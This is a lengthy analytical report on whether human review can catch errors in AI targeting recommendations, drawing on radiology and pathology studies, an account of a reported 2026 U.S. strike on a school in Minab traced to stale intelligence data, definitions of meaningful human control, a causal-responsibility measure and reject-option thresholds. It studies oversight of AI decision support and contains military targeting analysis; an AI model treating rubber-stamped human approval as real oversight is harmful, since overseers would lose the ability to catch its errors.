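The closest recent evidence on how people check AI comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a follow-up visit can later show who was right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked suspicious areas. The first reader was an AI system in half the cases and another radiologist in the rest. The four reviewers could accept marks, dismiss them or add their own.

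The second readers removed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms, or 49 percent. They also wrongly dismissed 13 of 316 real cancers, or 4 percent. The AI, rather than a human first reader, had found all 13. Since the AI made about half the first readings, the second readers probably dismissed around 8 percent of the cancers it found.

This looks more like skepticism toward the machine than automation bias. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Radiologists also made more corrections when they knew that the first reader was an AI (19.1 percent compared with 13.6 percent). But the study shows how people review a machine they have good reason to doubt. The AI's errors were not rare, more than half of all the first readers' positive calls were wrong,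 and the researchers had told the radiologists how well the AI performed.

Radiologists did even better with brain scans. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), AI services raised 293 false alarms for bleeding in the brain, while radiologists who saw the AI's results raised only 4. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, compared with the AI's 45. More than a fifth of the AI's positive results were wrong, so errors were again common enough to keep the reviewers alert. The radiologists also had the whole scan and knew how to read it without help.

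Disagreement can be a useful signal in such cases. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) examined 86 instances in which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI and found that the radiologists were right in 76. This figure leaves out every case where the radiologists accepted a wrong answer, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many of the AI's errors its doctors would catch.

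In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), eight pathologists each reviewed tissue slides from 115 cases with an AI's help, and they missed the diagnosis 35 times in total. The model was also wrong in 19 of those 35. These shared errors came from only 6 cases, where the slides had flaws such as odd cuts or a cancer under a normal-looking surface. Poor slides can't be the whole explanation, because in 4 of the 6 cases pathologists had made the right diagnosis when they worked without the AI. Some pathologists seem to have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's answer.

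A targeting cell can't assume its reviewers will match the success rates in the first three studies. The doctors were experts in the AI's task, they saw the original images, and the AI was wrong often enough to keep them skeptical. A reviewer who works from an on-screen summary and approves hundreds of sound targets between mistakes has none of these advantages. The pathology result seems more relevant, because the errors clustered in a few hard cases and the reviewers made the same ones as the machine.

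### What a review removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and also rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. These rates are close to those of the radiologists who reviewed mammograms. The review removes 15 errors and about 48 real targets, and the share of correct recommendations on the list rises from 97.0 to 98.4 percent.

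Suppose the reviewer sees only the data that misled the machine and catches a tenth of its errors. The review removes 3 errors and leaves 27, so the list is 97.2 percent correct. The force loses the same 48 real targets and gains almost nothing. But a person has now approved every target on the list, and a commander who sees that will probably trust the list more.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share of errors caught | Errors left | Real targets rejected | Real targets lost per error removed |
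| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 10% | 27 | 48 | 16 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 50 | 33 |

The last column shows how bad a false engagement would have to be, relative to losing a real target, for the review to be worth having. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *k* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *r* the share of sound recommendations the reviewer rejects, that ratio is

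*r*(1 − *e*)/(*ke*).

With a ratio of ten to one, the review in the second row does more good than harm by this measure, while those in the last two rows do net harm. The reviewer in the last row is as skilled as the one in the second, but the machine has improved so much that most of what the reviewer rejects is sound.

This calculation treats a rejected target as lost for good. If a rejection only sends the target back for another look, it may cause a few hours' delay, and a review with many false rejections can still be worthwhile. A real reviewer would also probably reject less as errors became rarer. Fewer real targets would then be rejected, but a larger share of the errors would get through, which is the prevalence effect.

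### A second signature

If one reviewer misses half the errors, a force might add a second. This works well when the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Of 30 wrong recommendations, 15 get past the first reviewer and 7 or 8 get past both.

But suppose 20 of the 30 errors come from out-of-date records, and every reviewer works from those same records. The other 10 are mistakes in reading an image, and each reviewer catches half of the ones that reach them. One reviewer leaves 25 errors, two leave about 22, and three leave about 21. Adding more reviewers can't bring the total below 20. If each reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the sound targets they see, three reviewers together reject about 138. With a recent photograph of each site, a single reviewer who catches half of all the errors leaves 15.

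Rereading the same record adds no evidence, and a second image model trained on similar pictures adds little. A recent photograph adds some because it can show children's play equipment, which is far more common at schools than at naval bases.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing one another's conclusions, or the machine's. Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. One was to have two people search together, which did not help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In the fracture study, the radiologists' agreement score, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they had the AI's help. Some of that rise may be because more of them were right. But if they all followed the same advice, seven matching opinions are much weaker evidence than they appear.

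### The school in Minab

The U.S. strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, is the clearest known case of many people relying on the same bad data. The account below comes mostly from press reports about a military inquiry that the Pentagon had not released by mid-October. Those reports rely largely on unnamed officials, so the details may change.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the compound. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). U.S. military intelligence continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

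In 2019 an American intelligence analyst studying possible future targets noticed the change and recorded it in a digital system, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in June 2026 (published in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали*, 2026). That system was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the correction never reached commanders. Staff checked the same site several times in later years but did not change the entry.

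The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people update it by hand. Former officials told Bloomberg that at least two systems where analysts record what they see in images had never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria was 10 to 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the most important part of the work took more than a year. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with MARS, a more automated system that uses machine learning, but the project is running late.

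Three sources told CNN that people had repeatedly warned before the strike that old intelligence needed to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which draws on the same reporting. At the pace of the North Korean update, checking a thousand entries would have taken months.

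Officers at Central Command then worked out the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times reported and Futurism quotes. On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the ground beside it. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the total above 175.

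*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarizes a longer investigation that Bloomberg published in September. According to Bloomberg, some people at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

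The staff's expectation and Palantir's reply can both be sincere and still leave outdated records undetected. Software that displays a record accurately doesn't check whether it is still true unless someone has designed it to compare the record with newer evidence. Staff who believed that Maven made this comparison had less reason to make it themselves, and in the review calculation they were counting on a second check that didn't take place.

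Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff had almost removed another check. Калинин reports that the cuts came to about 90 percent and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team examined the Minab site before the strike.

It is less clear why the repeated checks after 2019 failed. According to the New York Times, targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concludes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military, unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. But if the old images dated from about 2019, they should already have shown the wall, and some reviewers may have missed it. Most of the surrounding area was military, and in May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, described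 the school as on an active cruise missile base. A reviewer who expected a military site would have found one in nearly every part of the picture. More careful reviewers might have helped if the wall was visible and overlooked, but not if the images were older than the wall.

The 2019 analyst's note shows that a person can catch a rare error of this kind. About seven years before the attack, the analyst looked at evidence that did not depend on the database and drew the right conclusion. But the correction never got into the official database.

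The military has still not released an official account of the strike. Cooper had an Air Force general from outside his command investigate, and the findings reached Central Command in April. The Jerusalem Post reported that, as of early July, the military had not ordered the fuller intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen senators asked for the findings in July. It also reports that President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us." In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

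### Was AI to blame?

Early speculation centered on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Investigators considered whether an AI model was at fault, but the later reports trace the mistake to the old intelligence, and none identifies a model that proposed the school.

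*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that the failure was institutional. U.S. forces struck a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, killing at least 42 people, and killed 10 civilians there in 2021 after misidentifying them. In both cases, Crootof writes, people read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. A 2022 plan to prevent such mistakes led to a civilian-protection program, for which the Pentagon had hired about 166 people. Hegseth later cut the program. Crootof also reports that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

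The evidence so far mostly supports this view. A stale entry would also have misled a targeting cell using paper maps, and the unconnected databases are older than Maven. Without the software, the analyst's note would still have gone unnoticed.

However, AI can make an institutional weakness more dangerous, and Crootof accepts that it spreads the effects of bad data faster. If 3 percent of a database's entries are wrong, a staff preparing 10 targets a day from it will include a wrong one about every three days, while a staff preparing 1,000 a day will include about 30 a day and have far less time to check each target. The expectation that Maven would notice old intelligence was also a belief about AI, and if the September report is right, people acted on it. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets struck that day were based on entries as old as the school's.

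## What meaningful human control requires of an accurate system

Officers worked out the coordinates for the Minab strike, so it is consistent with Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A human decision before each attack therefore does not guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake. Whatever else is needed is usually called "meaningful human control", and people have disputed what that requires since campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013.

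### Three definitions

Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, campaigned out of concern about weapons that choose their own targets. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarizes the basic requirements that came out of the debate. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the setting in which they use it. People must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable.

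In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control with two conditions, tracking and tracing, that apply to the people and the machine together. The definition does not depend on an operator watching a weapon. Tracking requires this combined system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021). Tracing requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and be morally responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons.

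In the search for launchers, the image model scores vehicles by how they look, so a playground next to a launcher does not change the score. The search can still meet the tracking condition if a reviewer notices the playground and can stop the attack. It fails the tracing condition if only an engineer who left the project last year knows that most flags at the halfway threshold are wrong.

This definition does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies the concept to generative AI, notes that a highly automated system can be under a high degree of human control. It cites a distinction between causal control, the technical ability to intervene, and normative control, which requires a competent authority to intervene with good information and good reasons. An analyst with an abort button and 20 seconds to review each name has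 causal control but very little normative control.

The philosophers' definition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A commander may want the launcher destroyed tonight, while a lawyer wants to wait until the playground is empty. Calvert describes a scale, taken from research on self-driving cars, that runs from "distal" reasons, such as society's norms, to "proximal" ones, such as what the driver wants at that moment. Designers can use the scale to list whose reasons a system should respond to, but it doesn't determine which reasons should take priority.

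The U.S. government avoids the word "control", and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). Under the American wording, a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to send a weapon, without seeing each target it attacks.

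David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to an attack and AI that controls it. If people approve everything a decision support system proposes, however, the system effectively controls the choice of targets.

### The rules in 2026

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most new kinds before development and again before fielding. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update. Better definitions would not make the policy permanent. The expert Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive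 without asking Congress.

Several members of Congress have tried to require human judgment by law. Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described final passage of the Senate rules as uncertain and the House version of the bill as less extensive.

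In July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment," according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The Pentagon has meanwhile been expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth told lawmakers in April that the military would soon have a new command for autonomous warfare (Common Dreams, *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

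Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition of control. In 2018 the UN's group of government experts stated that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" both needed further elaboration, according to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). In 2023 states asked the group to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be binding. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The consensus rule lets a single government block a text, which favors phrases vague enough for everyone to accept.

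### Measuring the reviewer's share

In their 2018 article, Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose measuring how much a person contributes to a decision. Call the machine's classification of a vehicle *Y* and the final outcome, attacked or not attacked, *Z*. The person's share of causal responsibility is

responsibility = H(*Z*|*Y*)/H(*Z*).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has probability *p*, its entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who knows the machine's output, *Y*. Douer and Meyer attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person.

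Suppose the search system uses the strict threshold of 3.03 and flags 49 launchers and 12 other vehicles. A reviewer checks only these 61 flags, using the radio intercepts from the earlier example (a *d′* of 2), and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The reviewer approves about 47 launchers and 5 other vehicles, or 84 percent of the flags. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The force attacks about 0.5 percent of the 10,000 vehicles, so H(*Z*) is 0.0463 bits per vehicle.
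2. The outcome for an unflagged vehicle is certain, because nobody attacks it. A flagged vehicle has an 84 percent chance of attack, which leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty. Only 0.6 percent of vehicles are flagged, so H(*Z*|*Y*) is 0.0038 bits.
3. Dividing 0.0038 by 0.0463 gives the reviewer 8 percent of the responsibility.

The reviewer's share of the responsibility depends heavily on the machine's threshold. At the halfway threshold, the same reviewer would see 754 flags, approve 63, and have 57 percent of the responsibility. Neither the machine's nor the reviewer's ability to tell launchers from trucks changes with the threshold, but the reviewer has much more to decide at the lower one.

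In Douer and Meyer's example, where targets make up 20 percent of the objects, the person's share falls below 20 percent when the machine's *d′* is more than twice the person's, and is very close to zero when it is more than three times the person's. If the person and the machine are equally good and both very good, the person's share is about half.

These figures assume that the machine is set to give the two kinds of error the same values as the person does. If the machine discriminates three times as well but its threshold (expressed as a likelihood ratio) is more than ten times higher or lower than the person's, the person's share rises from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. The person then has good reason to discount the advice, because it reflects someone else's view of how serious each kind of error is.

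The model gives the same result whether the person must approve each attack or may only veto it. In both designs, the person weighs the same evidence and chooses whether to engage. The designs differ only in which choice requires pressing a button. Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In their view, people contribute significantly only if they have independent information or are better than the system at some part of the task.

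### A test with 90 students

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in two experiments, with 60 students in one and 30 in the other. The students played factory inspectors who had to decide whether a rectangle came from a population of longer, defective items or shorter, intact ones. A red or green signal showed the machine's judgment. Douer and Meyer controlled how well each student could do alone by changing how much the two populations overlapped, and they calculated each student's actual share from 100 trials with each of two machines.

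| Student's *d′* | Machine's *d′* | Machine's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 1 | Right for the student | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | Right for the student | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | Right for the student | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Right for the student | 12% | 46% and 43% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Far too low | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares were highly correlated (0.98) across the six groups, but a correlation shows only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In the fourth row, which both experiments tested, the students' measured share was more than three times the predicted share.

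Those students overestimated their own ability and overrode a machine much better than they were. Their combined *d′* was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the lights. In the last row, the machine showed red for 80 percent of the items, and only half of those signals were right. Students sensibly discounted the red signals but also made little use of the green ones, 99 percent of which were right.

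If anything, these students interfered too much with the machine's advice rather than rubber-stamping it. But their situation was very different from that of reviewers who see a wrong target once every few hours and may never learn that it was wrong. For the students, 40 percent of the items were defective, they learned at once whether they had been right, and they could always see the rectangle for themselves.

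### A good reviewer can have a small share

A person who rarely overrides an accurate system may still be in control of it. The formula can't show this because it measures how much the person changes the outcome, not whether those changes improve it. The table below compares four ways of handling the 61 flags.

| What the reviewer does | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of responsibility |
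| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 49 | 12 | 0% |
| Checks each flag against radio intercepts | 47 | 5 | 8% |
| Catches every mistake and rejects no launchers | 49 | 0 | 10% |
| Tosses a coin for each flag | 24 | 6 | 20% |

The coin-tosser's share is twice that of a perfect reviewer. If the machine made no mistakes, the perfect reviewer's share would be zero, as would that of someone who approved everything without looking.

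Douer and Meyer could reply that their theoretical measure assumes a rational person, which rules out tossing coins. They also present it as a description and do not recommend maximizing the share. That is a fair answer, but it means no particular share can serve as a standard for meaningful control. If the machine is known to make mistakes, a low share is still a useful warning that nobody may be catching them. To find out, the force has to measure how often the reviewer stops an attack when the machine is wrong.

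The model also assumes that error rates are known and constant. In war they are often unknown, and the reviewer's ability changes during a shift. Suppose tiredness cuts the reviewer's *d′* from 2 to 1. A reviewer who allows for this will rely more on the machine and approve about 10 of the 12 wrong flags instead of 5. Their share of responsibility falls only from 8 percent to 4, but false engagements double.

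*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to conditions that change over time. Saad and Meyer warn of a "Responsibility Cliff", in which fatigue or another change in a person's ability alters how much the machine influences the decision. Human review that worked in a morning test may therefore add much less at the end of a night shift.

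### Causing an attack and deserving blame

Causal share is different from moral responsibility. An officer who approves 61 attacks without looking has a causal share of zero under the formula, but may be seriously at fault for not looking. The model also averages over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for a particular strike. Douer and Meyer acknowledge both limits.

They are mostly concerned with the opposite injustice, where an operator is blamed for something they could not have prevented. They repeat an example from Horowitz and Scharre in which a person sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorize an attack whenever a light comes on. There is technically a human in the loop, but that person knows only that the light is on and so has no basis for refusing. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs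 the impact in a crash.

People do assign blame this way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, members of the public rated how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident, each on a scale from 0 to 100. As the paper's full title states, people blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. An inquiry into a mistaken strike could easily blame the last officer who approved the target for an error that officer could not reasonably have avoided.

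The causal measure does not settle the moral question, but buyers can use it to check, before a system is deployed, how much influence its design leaves operators. If operators would have almost none, holding them responsible for the system's errors would be unfair. The buyers would then have to give operators a real way to catch errors or accept responsibility themselves.

### Control before the search begins

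People can also control a system by deciding how it will work before it examines any vehicles. Under the formula, such decisions count as the machine's contribution because they affect its output, *Y*. Suppose a commander raises the threshold from 1.5 to 3.03 and the reviewers then approve every flag. The reviewers' share is zero, so the formula shows no human responsibility, even though the commander's decision removed 98 percent of the false alarms and made the system miss 44 launchers it would have flagged at the lower threshold.

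Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar whose work Calvert reviews, argues that military control is distributed in this way and need not involve a direct link between a person and the weapon. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Calvert also discusses, describe three forms of control:

- In "boxed" autonomy, a person confines the system to set limits.
- In "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event.
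- In "supervised" autonomy, a person watches throughout and intervenes when necessary.

Their later work suggests rules that set the kind of human control according to the mission, the location and how the weapon performs its task. For example, a weapon that intercepts missiles over open sea might need only preset limits on where and when it operates, while one used in a town would need a person to approve every attack.

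Upstream control depends on how well people predict the circumstances in which the system will act. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a hypothetical arrow that steers itself back onto the path its archer chose. The arrow follows the archer's intention, although nobody controls it in flight. This helps when the wind changes, but if a child walks in front of the target, the arrow still does what the archer originally intended.

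Machine-learning systems make such predictions harder because, as ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out, nobody can reliably foresee how they will behave in conditions unlike those they were trained in. A commander who sets a sensible threshold for the desert may not know that half the launchers have since moved into town.

In the Minab strike, an Iranian naval base was a reasonable class of target, and the boundaries of the attack could have been sensible too. The mistake was in the record for one building. A reviewer with a recent photograph might have noticed that it was a school, but a rule excluding any record that nobody had checked for five years might also have prevented the strike, without relying on anyone to notice. Upstream rules are probably more dependable than individual reviewers for known weaknesses like stale data, while a person looking at the particular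 target is more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a rule about.

### Three policies

Governments that accept these criticisms of the human in the loop still disagree about what should replace it.

One policy is to keep individual review and make it more demanding. The House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The person in the room who presses a button when a light comes on would satisfy that wording. But the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, which would do much more to prevent mistakes.

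Individual review keeps a person responsible for each death and lets the reviewer consider unanticipated facts about a target. But it is slow, and reviewers tend to miss rare errors. If the machine is much better than the person at the whole task, the person's interventions can make results worse, as they did for the weaker students.

A second policy is to automate more of the individual decisions and hold commanders responsible for the conditions they set. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of human control with command. It argues that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their abilities so that people can control them. An earlier work with the same main title, *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposes "advance control directives" as a way to keep people morally and legally responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

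Command suits missile defense, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. It is a much weaker safeguard if commanders don't know the system's error rates or if conditions change after they give their instructions. Command also makes it easy to describe any loss of control as delegation. A commander who gives an order approving a default threshold without knowing how many civilians it puts at risk has not really exercised judgment.

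The third policy is to limit the systems themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people, and wants humans to supervise the rest effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Its case is strongest for attacks on people out of uniform, whom software can recognize only by weak signs that many civilians share. ARI grants that the opposing case is serious, because AI can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match. If a machine made fewer identification mistakes than soldiers, banning it would also lead to deaths.

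A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision support systems such as Maven, because people formally approve the targets the software proposes. To limit these systems, governments would have to restrict how the software proposes targets or how people approve them, for example by banning scores for individual people or capping the number of targets a team may approve in a day.

Douer and Meyer think states will have to choose between full autonomy and less capable systems. They expect that if systems keep improving while a person stays in the loop, reviewers will satisfy a regulation but have no real effect. Their argument is convincing when the reviewer has the same data as the machine and is worse at interpreting it. It is much weaker for planned strikes, where staff often have days to find evidence the machine never had.

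### What a real review needs

A review can prevent mistakes only if the reviewer can notice that a target is wrong and stop the attack. That requires independent information, enough time, competence and the authority to refuse.

**Independent information.** Reviewers need a second source that could be right when the first is wrong. The House bill's requirement of a non-AI source would often provide one, but not always. The outdated database behind the Minab strike was not AI, and checking an AI-generated target against it would have confirmed the mistake. A second AI model working from a satellite photograph taken the day before would have been a better check.

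Meaningful human control requires enough time to check each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were speaking at a September 16, 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the U.S. House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Their testimony was expert opinion rather than new data, but arithmetic supports it. If finding and reading a recent photograph takes ten minutes, a team of 20 can check 120 targets an hour, far fewer than the 1,000 decisions the Army set as a goal for such a team.

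When a reviewer runs out of time, the outcome depends heavily on whether the reviewer must approve each attack or may only veto it. Suppose the reviewer with the radio intercepts gets through only half of the 61 flags. The force attacks about 23 launchers and 2 other vehicles if attacks need approval, and about 48 launchers and 8 other vehicles if they go ahead unless the reviewer objects. Douer and Meyer found no difference between the two designs because they modeled a person who always makes a decision.

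**Competence.** Reviewers need to know how to identify a launcher, how often the machine is wrong in the area they are searching, and when it is better than they are. The students who overrode a superior machine lacked that last piece of knowledge. Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practice. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's draft defense bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills".

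**Authority to refuse without penalty.** Some operators are responsible for preventing errors but have no power to act on what they see, a situation researchers call a responsibility–authority double bind. Formal authority to refuse is not enough if using it harms an officer's career. Suppose the force considers a false engagement ten times as bad as a miss, so that it should attack only when it is more than 91 percent certain the target is real. A reviewer who expects ten times as much trouble for rejecting a real launcher as for approving a truck has a personal threshold of 9 percent. Even with excellent information and plenty of time, this reviewer could approve nearly everything.

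Reviewers can't create most of these conditions. Commanders set the pace and the penalties, and procurement officials decide which data appear on the screen. If a commander demands 1,000 decisions an hour from a team that can properly check 120, the commander has in effect decided to attack targets that nobody has verified. When one of those targets turns out to be a school, most of the responsibility belongs to the commander and the officials who accepted that arrangement, even if a junior analyst gave the final approval.

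## Designing and testing the threshold and the review together

Twenty reviewers who each need ten minutes to check a vehicle properly can check 120 vehicles in an hour. At the halfway threshold, the search system flags 754 vehicles. If the force needs its answer within the hour, it has to choose which vehicles people will check and decide what happens to the rest.

### Two thresholds

With two thresholds, the force dismisses vehicles that score below the lower one and refers those in the middle to analysts, who look for more evidence. Vehicles above the upper threshold become proposed targets, but someone still has to verify each one before an attack.

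The standard rule for placing the two thresholds is Chow's rule, published in 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give its two-class form. Count either kind of error as one unit of loss and a referral as *c*. If *P* is the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, dismissing it loses *P* on average, proposing it loses 1 − *P*, and referring it loses *c*. The force should choose whichever loses least:

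- Dismiss the vehicle if *P* is below *c*.
- Refer it if *P* is between *c* and 1 − *c*.
- Propose it as a target if *P* is above 1 − *c*.

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, analysts should receive every case with an estimated probability of being a real target between 20 and 80 percent. If it is more than half as bad, referral is never worthwhile. The rule assumes that analysts are always right. If they get 10 percent of the referred cases wrong, a referral is 0.3 times as bad as an error instead of 0.2, and the range for referral shrinks to between 30 and 70 percent.

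When one error is worse than the other, the lower threshold depends on how bad a miss is and the upper one on how bad a false engagement is. If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss and a referral is a fiftieth as bad as a miss, the thresholds are 2 percent and 99.8 percent. About 500 of the 10,000 vehicles fall between them, and only about 2 launchers score above the upper one. So when targets are rare and false engagements are much worse than misses, Chow's rule itself sends nearly every serious candidate to a person.

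But the team can check only 120 vehicles. *MOBA* (Guan, 2019) describes an older model for this situation, in which the designer specifies a penalty for each of the two errors and the largest share of cases that people can take. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that a limit on referrals leads to the same kind of rule as a penalty for each one. A force that limits its reviewers' time therefore implicitly sets a penalty for each referral.

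| Vehicles people can check | Lower threshold | Launchers they see | Launchers dismissed unseen | Lowest probability referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61 | 3.03 | 49 | 51 | 50% |
| 120 | 2.55 | 67 | 33 | 19% |
| 240 | 2.14 | 80 | 20 | 6% |
| 754 | 1.50 | 93 | 7 | 1% |

With 120 checks, the first vehicle left unchecked has a 19 percent chance of being a launcher. Doubling the team would bring 13 more launchers to the reviewers. To bring them another 13, the force would need more than three times as many reviewers again.

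These figures include the proposed targets, because verifying them takes reviewers' time too. If the force sets the upper threshold at 91 percent, the probability it requires for an attack, 21 launchers and on average 0.7 other vehicles score above it. That leaves 46 launchers and 52 other vehicles in the middle zone. Reviewers still need to verify the vehicles above the threshold, because if the area also holds the 50 fuel tankers that the image model confuses with launchers, about 11 of them will be among those vehicles.

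### What a score between two thresholds can't catch

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for software to refer a case. One is ambiguity, where the data don't separate the classes. The tankers are an example, and more training pictures won't help if they lack the feature that distinguishes the two. The other is novelty, where an object is unlike anything in the training data because the force has moved to a new country, a sensor has broken or the enemy has built a decoy.

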